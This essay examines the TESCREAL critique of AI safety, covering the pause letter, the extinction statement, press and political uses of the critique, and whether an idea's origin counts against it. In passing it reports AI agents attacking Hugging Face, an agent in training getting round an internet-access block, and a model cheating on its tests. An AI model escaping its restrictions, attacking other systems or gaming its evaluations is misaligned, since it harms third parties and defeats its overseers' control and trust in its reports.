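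Safety researchers increasingly treat Gebru and Torres's engineering point as part of their field. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) has sections on "defining the system's purpose", checking that a system works as specified, and the risk of losing control. Its contributors want more research on how to define the purpose of general-purpose AI and check that it works as specified, while Gebru thinks developers should build systems whose purpose they can already define.

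## How the argument has been used in public, and with what effect

In 2021 Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell published "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", the paper over which Gebru lost her job at Google. They warned that companies were training language models on too much unchecked text, and that fluent output would fool people into thinking the models understood it. Two years later the Future of Life Institute cited the paper in its letter asking for a pause in AI training. The four researchers objected, and their reply brought the argument about ideology into a dispute that newspapers worldwide were covering.

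### The pause letter and the reply

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called for a six-month pause on AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, to be imposed by governments if AI labs would not agree to it. More than 31,000 people signed the letter. It warned of propaganda, lost jobs, and "nonhuman minds" that might one day replace humans. Its notes cited both "Stochastic Parrots" and Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.

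Gebru and her co-authors replied in a statement that DAIR (2023) published on 31 March. They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks to identify synthetic media, but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. They called longtermism a "dangerous ideology" that ignores the harm AI systems already do, and described the institute as broadly committed to a future of enhanced posthumans, space colonies and trillions of digital people. They demanded that companies disclose their training data and model designs and take responsibility for what their products produce.

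A lawmaker who had never heard of longtermism could support those demands. The letter also called for outside audits and for developers to be liable for harm, so the two groups disagreed more about the reasons for regulation than about the rules.

The letter claimed that society had "hit pause" on other technologies with potentially catastrophic effects, and a footnote listed human cloning and eugenics among the examples. Gebru and her colleagues also objected to this, because eugenics had done actual harm, not just potential harm. They were right, since California, for example, had sterilised people under eugenic policies. But the letter listed eugenics as something society had been right to stop, which counts a little against the idea that its writers were carrying on the eugenicists' work.

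The statement also explains the AGI race differently from the paper Gebru and Torres published a year later. It describes the race as a set of decisions "driven by the profit motive" and mentions longtermism only to explain why the letter's writers worried about the wrong things.

Mitchell made a more practical objection in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. She said it was unclear what "more powerful than GPT4" meant, and that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have". She also said the letter promoted a story about AI that suited the institute's supporters. The Musk Foundation was a major donor to the institute.

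Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, answered that citing a paper did not imply that its authors endorsed the letter. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) added that the letter did not ask for a ban on all AI research or on products already for sale. No leading company paused.

### The extinction statement

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) reported that more than 350 people had signed, including Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* explains that the sentence was kept short to start a discussion and show how many experts took the danger seriously.

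The signatories included many people whom someone tracing the TESCREAL bundle would recognise, such as Ray Kurzweil, Hilary Greaves, Jaan Tallinn, Dustin Moskovitz and Holden Karnofsky. The climate campaigner Bill McKibben, the security expert Bruce Schneier and Allison Macfarlane, a former head of the US nuclear regulator, signed too. So did Atoosa Kasirzadeh. She and Gyevnár later found in their reviews that most published safety research is ordinary engineering, so a person can believe that and still worry about extinction.

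Shiri Dori-Hacohen, a computer scientist at the University of Connecticut, is harder to place in either camp. The pause letter had cited her work too, and she complained that AI did not need to reach human-level intelligence to make existing dangers worse. Two months later she signed the extinction statement. Her complaint was consistent with signing, because her research was about how present-day AI could worsen threats such as nuclear war.

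Altman signed the statement but had not signed the letter. Critics can reasonably point out that the letter would have stopped his company's work for six months, while the statement committed him to nothing. Safety researchers can reasonably reply that a chief executive does not normally tell customers that his industry might kill them.

Gebru and others again said that talk of extinction drew attention away from people AI was already hurting. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, replied that societies can manage several risks at once and that supporters of the center's statement on extinction risk also cared about bias and misinformation.

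### The Financial Times, Scientific American and Prospect

The word TESCREAL spread through opinion columns. On 10 May 2023 Anjana Ahuja introduced it to readers of the Financial Times in a column called "We need to examine the beliefs of today's tech luminaries". Columns in Scientific American and Prospect followed in December 2023 and January 2024. All three came out before the finished paper.

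In Scientific American's *Tech Billionaires Need to Stop Trying to Make the Science Fiction*, the science-fiction writer Charles Stross called TESCREAL "essentially a theological program" that justifies making rich men richer. He was writing about Elon Musk, Jeff Bezos, Peter Thiel, Mark Zuckerberg and Marc Andreessen, and mentioned no safety researchers.

Stross also traced the bundle to a different source, the American magazine fiction of Hugo Gernsback and John W. Campbell, which he thinks passed on racism, eugenics and a love of frontiers to the boys who read it. He described cosmism as the Russian movement inspired by Nikolai Fyodorov, but the C in the acronym stands for the modern version associated with Ben Goertzel. He wrote that effective altruism neglects present suffering for the sake of a better future centuries away. That is wrong about the movement as a whole, whose largest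 funder gives more to global health than to any other cause. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, objected that the billionaires Stross attacked had done a great deal for human progress.

Prospect's *Two warring visions of artificial intelligence*, by the media scholar Ethan Zuckerman, is more careful. Zuckerman acknowledged that Gebru and Torres had coined "TESCREAL" as a criticism and that he was using it the same way. He also accepted that both "doomers" and "accelerationists" sincerely believe they are protecting future people. He objected mainly that their quarrel leaves out the biases of existing systems. An analysis of 15 million websites used to train language models had found that American and British sources dominated, and he wanted developers to collect more knowledge from poorer countries.

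Zuckerman used the history to explain Altman's brief removal from OpenAI in November 2023, which he said appeared to stem from a debate about AI's dangers. Many journalists thought so at the time. A law firm's review for OpenAI later concluded that the directors had lost trust in Altman and had not acted out of concern about safety or the pace of development. OpenAI paid for that review, but Helen Toner, one of the directors who removed him and who had ties to effective altruism, also said that Altman had withheld information from the board. The directors' beliefs were an easy explanation for people who knew about them, but they were probably not the main reason for the decision.

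### How rationalists replied

Rationalists at first disagreed about whether to reply. One wrote friendly emails to Gebru and Bender, praising their research, and invited others to do the same. Some commenters on his post thought the critics were a handful of people who would never argue in good faith. Another later wrote that this view had been obviously wrong and that the community should have made more attempts to make peace.

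Ozy Brennan's *The TESCREAL Bungle*, the best-known reply, mostly disputes the grouping, but it also applies Torres's method to Torres's own views. Brennan quotes Torres's calls to slow or halt technological innovation and to end economic growth, and asks what would then happen to premature babies who need machines to survive. Brennan concedes that Torres may have overstated these views. The argument is effective in debate, but it doesn't bear on whether AI safety came out of transhumanism.

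Torres presented it as worrying that people in these movements raise money, advise governments, court influential supporters and coach one another on talking to journalists. Brennan's other point, which is more useful for judging the press coverage, is that every social movement does these things. Gebru and Torres have also given talks, written for magazines and recruited allies, and nobody should hold that against them.

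### From First Monday to "Whose Safety?"

Academic use of the argument grew from one issue of First Monday. Hendrix (2024) reports in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* that Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, of the New York research institute Data & Society, introduced the issue by arguing that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limit what computer scientists can publish. The issue contained Gebru and Torres's paper and Ahmed and colleagues' study of how the AI safety community forms its judgements, both of which later writers often cite.

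Some of these citations are weak evidence of the argument's effect. *Strategic misrecognition and speculative rituals in generative AI*, a journal article, lists both the 2023 statement and the TESCREAL paper among its references, which shows that the argument has readers in other disciplines but not that anyone has tested it.

*Whose Safety?* (November 2026), by Mírian Silva and Serena Oduro, applies the TESCREAL critique's historical argument to the safety frameworks of AI companies, which set out the abilities a model must not have unless the company first adds safeguards. Most frameworks cover the same three dangers: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. They have no threshold for a model that systematically disadvantages Black people applying for jobs or housing. Silva and Oduro attribute this omission to the safety movement's idea of intelligence, which they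 argue descends from eugenicists who ranked human worth.

The omission is real, but the explanation is doubtful. If the movement's ancestry caused it, companies with few ties to the movement should behave differently. Two such companies do, since Nvidia's framework covers "unlawful discrimination at scale" and Cohere's covers discriminatory results in ordinary use. But Meta's and Amazon's frameworks concentrate on catastrophic dangers, and neither company came out of effective altruism. A simpler explanation is that they copied a template. METR, which began inside a research centre founded by Paul Christiano, helped to develop the idea of such frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic was the first company to adopt one. On this explanation, the safety community still has a lot of influence over what companies count as a danger, but that influence doesn't depend on beliefs inherited from Francis Galton.

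Silva and Oduro also used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences. They found 2,182 safety papers, of which eight mentioned race and none named Black communities. They acknowledge that this result follows partly from their definitions, which counted most work on social bias as ethics rather than safety. They say that three of their measures avoid this problem, but one of the three, how often safety papers mention race, does not, because a paper about race would usually have been classified as ethics already.

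Their vocabulary count is better evidence. Of the 254 papers in both fields that focused on race, only three described racial harm in the language of safety. Some of the others found that filters for toxic language, which developers install to make models safer, work badly for speakers of African American English. Safety researchers ought to care about this harm because a safety measure causes it.

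They also found that only 28 of the safety papers, or 1.3 per cent, were mainly about scheming, controlling AI systems, dangerous capabilities or biological risk. One would expect more if Bostrom's fears still guided the field's research. But much of that work appears outside conferences, so the count understates it.

Several of these critics also have ties to Data & Society. It employs Metcalf and Oduro, and Religion News Service describes Torres as an affiliate scholar there. Someone could diagram these ties much as critics diagram those within effective altruism, but readers would still need to judge each paper separately.

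### Andreessen and US officials

People who oppose regulating AI tell a similar history. In June 2023 Andreessen published an essay called "Why AI Will Save the World", which described the fear of AI as a cult like earlier ones that expected the end of the world. He borrowed an idea from economics, that "Baptists" supported banning alcohol out of conviction and "bootleggers" supported it because they profited from selling alcohol illegally. In his version, the Baptists were people who sincerely feared AI, and the bootleggers were chief executives who wanted rules that would keep out competitors.

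Gebru and Torres also compare these beliefs to religion and distrust the chief executives. They want companies to stop pursuing AGI, while Andreessen wants companies to build it without interference. In his manifesto that October, he condemned "tech ethics" and "trust and safety" along with other reasons for slowing down, so he was attacking Gebru's field as well as Yudkowsky's.

After the attack on Altman's home in April 2026, Andreessen wrote on X that people who preach for "an apocalypse cult" bear moral and legal responsibility for their followers' violence, and added a photograph of Charles Manson. Religion News Service reported that the 20-year-old suspect faces 13 charges, including attempted murder, and had called himself an "AI safetyist" influenced by Yudkowsky. The suspect's parents and lawyer say he has a history of mental illness. Yudkowsky responded that "only law can prevent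 extinction".

The suspect's remarks are evidence that he had absorbed the fear, but poor evidence that Yudkowsky was responsible for what he allegedly did. Andreessen posted on the day of the attack, before anyone had time to investigate. People who believe the world is ending may be more likely to turn violent, as Torres has also warned, but that would be true even if they had good reason to believe it.

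US officials have used the connection too. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, accused the company on X of hiding behind the "sanctimonious rhetoric of 'effective altruism'" and said he would designate it a risk to the military's supply chain. Anthropic replied that no punishment would change its position on those two uses and that it would go to court.

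Hegseth used a company's links to effective altruism to dismiss a limit that many AI ethics researchers would want. Gebru and her co-authors had complained in 2023 about "digital border walls" and other uses of AI against vulnerable people, so they had their own reasons to oppose mass surveillance.

David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, made the bootlegger argument in October 2025 when he accused Anthropic of using fear to win regulations that would hurt start-ups. Dario Amodei answered that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers and that the California law it had supported exempted smaller companies. Officials have also criticised the accelerationists. In December 2023 Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, rejected their approach, saying, "You can't break things when you are talking about AI."

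The table compares what the three groups conclude from facts that they mostly agree on.

| Fact | Gebru, Torres and other critics | Andreessen and other opponents of regulation | Many safety researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many people who fear AI also hope it will bring paradise | Hope and fear both drive the race to build AGI, so companies should abandon it | The fear is a cult's prophecy, so governments should ignore it | The hope has no bearing on whether the danger is real |
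| Effective altruists paid for much of the early field | Rich donors set the agenda, and present harms lost out | Rich donors are lobbying for rules that slow everyone down | Hardly anyone else would pay for the work |
| Heads of AI companies signed the extinction statement | The warning makes their products sound powerful and makes them look responsible | They want rules that keep competitors out | Even people who profit from AI admit the danger |

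Each side has added an assumption that the history does not establish. Andreessen assumes that AI is not very dangerous, Gebru assumes that nobody can build AGI safely, and safety researchers assume that their technical arguments are sound.

### Whether talk of extinction distracts people

Since 2023, critics have predicted that fear of extinction will displace concern about present harms. Some leading figures do talk as if it should. When an interviewer asked Tegmark about dangers such as biometric surveillance, he said that once we are extinct "all these other issues cease to even matter" (quoted in *Whose Safety?*).

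Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the prediction in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or stressed its benefits. They then said how much various dangers worried them.

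In Hoes and Gilardi's experiment, headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but did not make them less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. Participants worried much more about immediate harms than about catastrophe, whichever headlines they read. The researchers registered their plans in advance, so they could not pick a convenient result afterwards. The results are good evidence against the simplest version of the claim, that hearing about extinction makes ordinary people care less about discrimination.

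The experiments are much weaker evidence about funding and legislation. A person can be very worried about two things at once, but a foundation with US$10 million cannot give the full amount to both, and a parliamentary committee has limited time. The participants also read a few headlines on one occasion, whereas critics object to years of lobbying and grant-making aimed at a small number of officials and donors, whom the experiments did not study.

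The evidence is patchy on whether concern about extinction has drawn attention away from present harms. In a 2023 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Erich Grunewald looked at policy, web searches, social media followers and fundraising, and concluded that it had probably not drawn much away. He was writing from inside the community, and he could not know how much attention present harms would have received otherwise.

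Silva and Oduro counted conference papers and found that safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025. Ethics papers rose from 318 to 1,213 and kept roughly the same share of all papers. At the machine learning and language conferences, which most engineers attend, the share of ethics papers had fallen to 4.2 per cent by 2025, compared with 6.4 per cent for safety.

In September 2025 California passed a law that makes the largest AI developers publish how they handle catastrophic risks. Two days after the governor signed it, new state rules against discrimination by automated hiring systems took effect. This is only one state, but it shows that regulating catastrophic risks need not prevent regulating discrimination.

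### Whether talk of safety shields companies

Gebru and Torres also predict that companies will use talk of safety to avoid accountability. If this prediction is right, we should expect companies to break their safety promises once keeping them becomes expensive, and to accept only rules that nobody can enforce.

In 2023 Anthropic promised in its policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and won a good deal of praise for it. A new version of the policy took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, told Time that it would help nobody for the company to stop while its rivals carried on. That may well be true, but it was also true when Anthropic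 made the promise.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 also fits the prediction. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI had agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. But President Trump had his own reasons for avoiding binding rules, since he had said he would never "stifle" AI. OpenAI had called for mandatory national regulation earlier that month, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it talks about safety only to avoid regulation. Sacks would say OpenAI wanted rules that hurt its competitors. The shield theory and the bootlegger theory make opposite predictions here, and supporters of each can explain away the evidence for the other.

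OpenAI's conduct that summer is the best evidence on the other side. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, it paused part of the training of its newest models for two weeks. It also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run (training by trial and error) on hold until 28 August, as it reported in *Path to Astra* (September 2026). On 20 September an agent in training got round a block on internet access. OpenAI then stopped all other training and testing in which its most capable models could use tools, and said it would resume only when it had better safeguards. The Wall Street Journal reported a week later that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within set limits in tests.

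A company that treated safety purely as advertising would have released the model. OpenAI lost weeks of work and a flagship product while, according to Bloomberg, it was trying to raise at least US$30 billion.

OpenAI may have had less flattering reasons to pause. Its agents had already broken into another company, and the Federal Trade Commission was investigating several AI developers, so another accident could have been very expensive. OpenAI also chose when to stop and will choose when to start again. Its pauses came after other people had been harmed, whereas the promise that Anthropic dropped was meant to apply before anyone was harmed.

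Anthropic's record in one week of February 2026 is just as mixed. On Tuesday it weakened its pledge to pause, and by Friday it had risked a military contract worth up to US$200 million over surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its talk of safety did not protect it from the government and gave Hegseth something to attack. The evidence from 2026 therefore contradicts the claim that safety talk is nothing but cover. It supports a narrower complaint, shared by many safety researchers, that companies decide for themselves how much they will give up to keep their promises.

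### Damage to the field's reputation

No published study seems to have measured whether the TESCREAL argument has harmed AI safety's reputation. The obvious signs are mixed. The field has grown quickly since 2023 and governments now fund much of it, but Anthropic's leaders avoid the label "effective altruist" and hostile officials use it as an insult. Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud would explain the label's stigma at least as well as anything Gebru or Torres wrote.

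An experiment could separate the effect of the field's links to transhumanism from the effect of Bankman-Fried's donations. Researchers could show everyone the same technical finding, such as METR's report that a model cheated on its tests, and tell one group about the links, another about the donations, and a third nothing about the field's past. If the first group trusted the finding less than the third, learning about the links would have reduced trust somewhat. The researchers would need to include legislative staff and grant-makers as well as the general public, since most people have probably never heard the word TESCREAL.

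## Whether an idea's origin counts against it

If someone ran that experiment and found that people trusted METR's result less after hearing about the field's links to transhumanism, those people would probably be making a mistake. METR counted how often a model cheated, and it would have got the same number without those links. By contrast, the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction offers no evidence except the endorsement of several hundred prominent people, so readers have good reason to ask how those people came to believe it.

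### The genetic fallacy

The genetic fallacy, which the philosophers Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel named in 1934, is treating a claim's origin as enough to settle whether the claim is true. Maarten Boudry, a philosopher of science, gives an example in *Why the Genetic Fallacy is Not a Fallacy* (Blog of the APA, 2021). Nazi Germany was the first country to ban smoking in public, he writes, and German scientists were among the first to find that smoking causes cancer. When Western countries later considered similar bans, the tobacco industry was quick to mention the Nazis. This was a bad argument because the evidence that smoking kills does not depend on anyone's politics.

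In a 1938 book, Hans Reichenbach separated the "context of discovery" (how someone arrived at a theory) from the "context of justification" (whether there are good reasons to accept it). Philosophers have since widely agreed that the distinction matters, according to Ward's *The Value of Genetic Fallacies* (2010). Reichenbach wrote the book in Istanbul after losing his post in Berlin. The philosopher Amia Srinivasan writes in *Genealogy, Epistemology and Worldmaking* (2019) that he seems to have wanted an answer to the Nazis, who condemned theories of "Jewish origin", including his.

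Defenders of effective altruism accuse Gebru and Torres of the same error. *Against TESCREALISM*, a polemical blog post, asks whether having a eugenicist for a great-great-grandfather makes a person a eugenicist. It also imagines an enemy of democracy who invents a category called "Demotism", which groups democracy with fascism and communism, and then blames all three for the deaths that two of them caused. It points out that nobody rejects all of John Rawls's political philosophy because Rawls had some sympathy for eugenics.

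These are good replies to anyone who thinks AI must be safe because Julian Huxley was a eugenicist, but Gebru and Torres do not argue that, and their case for giving up AGI does not depend on the history. The blogger makes a similar mistake himself. He says he opposes the word "TESCREAL" partly because people who use it always seem to be arguing for something idiotic, and he spends much of the post on one bad article by another writer.

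*Argument Evaluation in Philosophy* (2019) treats the accusation of a genetic fallacy as a strategic move in a debate. The accusation can work that way because it lets the accuser dismiss an idea's history without discussing it.

### Beliefs that people would hold anyway

Xenophanes, a Greek philosopher of the sixth century BC, noticed that his countrymen imagined gods with human bodies and clothes. If horses could paint, he wrote, they would paint gods that looked like horses. This suggests that the Greeks would have pictured their gods as human whatever the gods looked like, so their confidence in that picture isn't evidence that it's accurate. But as Srinivasan points out, it doesn't show that the gods look nothing like us.

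Philosophers call this a debunking argument. It is meant to show that people would hold a belief whether or not it was true, because something other than the facts produced it. Srinivasan calls this "alethic indifference", from the Greek word for truth, while Boudry prefers the philosopher Guy Kahane's term, "off-track process". Boudry's best example is the Ouija board. People at a séance rest their hands on a glass and push it with muscle movements too small for them to notice, so it seems to move by itself and spell out messages from the dead. This doesn't prove that there are no ghosts, but it means the moving glass is no reason to believe in them.

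Boudry concludes that we can ignore a belief's origin only when we have overwhelming independent evidence for it, as we do with smoking. We lack such evidence for most beliefs that people argue about.

A bad origin can show that someone had no good reason for a belief without showing that the belief is false, so it proves less than critics often hope. In *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, Klement (2002) uses the example of a magic eight-ball, a toy that gives random answers to yes-or-no questions. If a friend got her belief from one, she had no good reason for it, but the toy is right about half the time. To conclude that she is wrong, we would have to know that her method was worse than random. Klement thinks such methods are rare, and gives the example of a teenager determined to believe the opposite of whatever his parents believe.

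Origins matter most when someone offers the belief itself as evidence. People often point out that hundreds of researchers fear extinction, and infer that the best explanation is that those researchers have seen a real danger. Klement shows that a critic can fairly answer an argument of this form with a better explanation of the belief. If a shared ideology or a generous funder explains the fear just as well, the number of frightened researchers no longer supports the claim that the danger is real, though this doesn't show that AI is safe.

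### An example with invented numbers

If 100 claims seem, at first sight, about as plausible as the claim that advanced AI will escape human control, and 20 of them are true, a reader who knows nothing else should give each one a 20 per cent chance of being true.

Now suppose a group of experts endorses 16 of the 20 true claims and 16 of the 80 false ones. They are four times as likely to endorse a true claim as a false one (80 per cent against 20 per cent). Half of the 32 claims they endorse are true, so their endorsement raises the chance that a claim is true from 20 to 50 per cent.

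Then the reader learns that ideology wholly explains what the experts say. They would endorse 80 per cent of such claims whether or not the claims were true. Out of 100 claims, 20 of them true, they would endorse 16 true ones and 64 false ones, so the chance that an endorsed claim is true returns to 20 per cent. It falls no further, because learning why the experts spoke gives the reader a reason to disregard their testimony but no evidence against the claim.

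Independent evidence can raise the chance again. The easiest way to calculate this is with odds. A 20 per cent chance means odds of 1 to 4, and the reader multiplies the odds by how much likelier the evidence is if the claim is true:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if true ÷ chance of the evidence if false)

If an experiment gives a positive result three times as often for true claims as for false ones, a positive result raises the odds to 3 to 4, which is a chance of three in seven, or about 43 per cent.

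| What the reader takes into account | Odds | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| First impressions only | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| Testimony, taken at face value | 4 to 4 | 50% |
| Testimony wholly explained by ideology | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| Testimony partly explained, so that it is only twice as likely if the claim is true | 2 to 4 | 33% |
| Testimony wholly explained, plus the independent experiment | 3 to 4 | 43% |
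| Testimony at face value, plus the independent experiment | 12 to 4 | 75% |

The last two rows show that an origin can still matter after some independent evidence has come in, since the claim's chance of being true is 43 per cent without the testimony and 75 per cent with it. With very strong evidence, the origin hardly matters. If the experiment's result were 1,000 times more likely if the claim were true than if it were false, the chance would be 99.6 per cent without the testimony and 99.9 per cent with it. The evidence on smoking is very strong in this way, but the evidence that AI will cause human extinction is not.

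Real cases are messier, partly because a reader may have got the starting figure of 20 per cent from the same experts whose testimony she later discounts. The experiment may not be fully independent either, if people who share the experts' outlook chose which experiments to run. A commenter on Boudry's essay raised a related problem. If clever people could argue equally well for either side of a question, but everyone who bothers to argue is already on one side, a reader would meet many strong arguments for that side, and they should not persuade her. This is a good reason to pay capable sceptics to look for faults in the case for AI risk.

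The rule behind this arithmetic is Bayes's theorem, a favourite of the rationalists. Richard Price, the minister who had it published after Thomas Bayes died, hoped it would support an argument for the existence of God. Atheists can still use the theorem, because anyone can check the proof.

### What a debunking argument has to show

Before a genealogical argument should lower anyone's confidence in a claim about AI, it has to meet four conditions:

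1. The history is accurate, and it explains why people hold the belief now and not just why a founder once held it.
2. The process that produced the belief would probably have produced it even if it were false.
3. The critic separately weighs any evidence that did not come from that process.
4. The critic does not assume that the belief is false in order to show that the process was a bad one, and accepts the same kind of argument against her own beliefs.

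Gebru and Torres's history is accurate enough for Yudkowsky and Bostrom, who came to AI through transhumanism. It does not explain why Geoffrey Hinton is afraid, so debunking Yudkowsky's reasons would not change how strong Hinton's are.

Transhumanism also explains some of the field's beliefs better than others. Someone who hopes to live forever has a motive to believe that superintelligence is possible and will arrive soon, since otherwise he may die before it can help him. The same hope less obviously gives him a reason to expect superintelligence to kill everyone, and Yudkowsky's transhumanism at first led him to the opposite conclusion. A critic could reply that predictions of doom bring attention and donations to the people who make them. That may be true, but this claim about incentives would need its own evidence and could apply to someone who had never heard of transhumanism.

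Independent evidence also supports some safety claims. Norbert Wiener warned about machines with the wrong goals before the Extropians existed, and researchers with no interest in a posthuman future can repeat the experiments on reward hacking.

### When a researcher should doubt her own beliefs

Upbringing and luck influence almost everyone's beliefs. The philosopher G. A. Cohen studied at Oxford, where his generation mostly accepted a distinction between statements true because of what their words mean and statements true because of how the world is. Philosophers of the same age at Harvard mostly rejected it, though they knew the same arguments. Cohen found it disturbing that he would probably have rejected it too if he had gone to Harvard.

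In *Irrelevant Influences*, Vavova (2016) tries to say when this kind of discovery should change a person's mind. In her main example, a woman in an experiment reads some data on pet therapy for sick elderly people and finds it convincing. The experimenters then tell her that half the participants had first watched a video with hidden cues that made them misread the data, but they won't tell her which half she was in.

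She cannot reassure herself by remembering how convincing the data looked, because it would have looked convincing either way. Vavova's rule is that a person in this position must estimate the chance that she is mistaken without relying on the disputed belief or her reasons for it, and then adjust her confidence to match. The rule does not apply to bare possibilities of error. The possibility that we are all brains in vats is no reason to doubt anything in particular, whereas a 50 per cent chance of having watched the wrong video is a reason to doubt the data.

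A student might learn about AI risk on an introductory course that effective altruists set up. She can ignore anyone who sneers that she believes in it only because she is the type of person who likes science fiction. The 2022 forecasting tournament should bother her more, because the superforecasters, who had fewer ties to effective altruism than the AI experts, thought extinction much less likely. She would do better to talk to people who took the arguments seriously and rejected them than to reread her course materials, which won't tell her which group is right. The same applies to a student who learned in an AI ethics laboratory that extinction is a fantasy.

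Philosophers disagree about how much it should count when someone discovers where a belief came from. Silva (2018), in *Etiological information and diminishing justification*, argues that such discoveries can by themselves weaken a person's justification, as when a believer learns that her faith is due to her religious upbringing. Yarandi (2023), in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, discusses "gray cases", where someone has reason to worry about a belief but not enough reason to give it up. Many people in AI safety are probably in this position.

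Srinivasan doubts that a debunking argument can show that someone lacks knowledge. She imagines a critic who says she is a feminist only because left-wing teachers indoctrinated her. She would reply that she reflected on women's experiences, including her own, rather than simply believing her teachers. The critic can reject this description only if he already thinks her conclusions are wrong. Arguments about AI often stall in the same way. A safety researcher says she followed the evidence, while her critic says she absorbed an ideology. Each description seems obvious to someone who has already decided whether the danger is real.

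Srinivasan also objects that debunkers tend to refute themselves. Their theories of knowledge have histories too, and philosophers who trained at Oxford in recent years are much more likely to hold the one that debunkers need most. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, finds a similar problem with attempts to discredit particular moral beliefs by explaining how they evolved. The same reasoning threatens all moral beliefs, including those the debunker wants to keep. Gebru and Torres's concern for equality also has a history, and they would rightly refuse to abandon it for that reason.

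According to Srinivasan, a person who keeps a belief after learning its history has to think of themselves as lucky. We are lucky, for instance, to have been born after Darwin. William Paley, who died in 1805, believed that God had designed each species. We can claim this kind of luck without embarrassment, because Paley would probably have changed his mind if he had seen Darwin's evidence. Luck is much harder to claim in a moral or religious dispute, where the other side may have seen the same evidence. The dispute about AI has elements of both. New evidence keeps arriving on whether AI systems will resist control, but no experiment will settle whether a future full of digital minds would be good.

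### Statistics and its eugenicist founders

Francis Galton coined the word "eugenics" in 1883. He developed the ideas of regression and correlation, which measure how closely two things vary together, largely by studying how parents' traits reappear in their children. Karl Pearson gave correlation its standard formula and became the first Galton Professor of Eugenics at University College London. Ronald Fisher, who later held the same chair, invented the analysis of variance and argued for randomised experiments. All three were committed eugenicists, and Pearson used his methods to argue against Jewish immigration to Britain.

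Critics of AI safety know this history. DAIR's reading list on the TESCREAL bundle includes Aubrey Clayton's article "How Eugenics Shaped Statistics". But researchers who study algorithmic bias still use regression, for example to test whether a lender charges Black customers more than white customers with the same income. They are right to use it, because the formula gives the same answer whoever uses it, and people who loathed Galton's politics have checked it many times.

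They don't have to accept everything else Galton, Pearson and Fisher believed. The table separates four parts of their work and gives a rough equivalent in AI safety for each.

| Part | In early statistics | In AI safety | How to judge it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Correlation, randomised experiments | Measuring when a model cheats to get a reward | Repeat the work |
| Claims of fact | Eminent families owe their success to inherited ability | A superintelligent AI will escape human control | Look for independent evidence, and discount testimony when an ideology explains it |
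| Categories | Races as fixed biological types, "feeble-mindedness" | "Existential risk", intelligence as a single scale | Ask what the definition takes in and leaves out |
| Purposes | Breeding a "fitter" population | Preventing deaths or, for some, securing a posthuman future | Moral argument |

Galton's work on families shows why factual claims need different treatment from methods. He correctly found that eminent men often had eminent relatives. But rich families pass on money, schooling and useful friends as well as genes, and his data could not separate these causes. He had strong reasons to want inheritance to be the explanation, so people should have been slow to take his word for it. The prediction that superintelligence will kill everyone deserves the same caution. Nobody can test it by repeating an experiment, and many of its defenders belong to a community that expected superintelligence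 before there was much evidence either way.

An old purpose can most easily survive unnoticed in a field's categories. A statistician can calculate a correct average for a group that should never have been treated as a natural group. In AI safety, the best example is "existential risk". Bostrom's classification includes both extinction and "permanent stagnation", in which humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity. By that definition, a peaceful and prosperous world that chose never to develop the most advanced technology could count as an existential catastrophe. A researcher may use the term for years to mean only the risk that everyone dies, but if she relies on someone else's estimate of existential risk, she may be counting outcomes that only a transhumanist would regret.

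It is harder to debunk a purpose by pointing to its origin than to debunk a factual belief that way. Someone who tries is claiming that people have missed the truth, and so has to assume that there are objective moral truths to miss. Kahane makes this point about evolutionary debunking arguments. Someone who objects to a posthuman future would do better to explain what is wrong with it than where the idea came from.

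In one way, AI safety hasn't earned the comparison with statistics. People with every kind of politics have used statistics for a century, while many safety methods are a few years old and have had far fewer hostile users. The history of statistics also shows that the purposes behind a method can persist when the method is kept. According to DAIR's page, officials at University College London were shocked to learn in 2018 that "race scientists" and neo-Nazis had been organising meetings at the college for four years. The college removed Galton's and Pearson's names from its buildings in 2020 but continued to teach correlation.

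### Which questions get asked, and whose harms count

Gebru and Torres's critique is strongest as a claim that the field's origins explain which questions researchers ask, whose injuries they count and what they mean by "safety". This complaint would stand even if every paper the researchers published were correct, so accusing Gebru and Torres of the genetic fallacy does not answer it. Similarly, if a medical institute studied heart disease only in men, women would have good reason to object even if all of its results were accurate.

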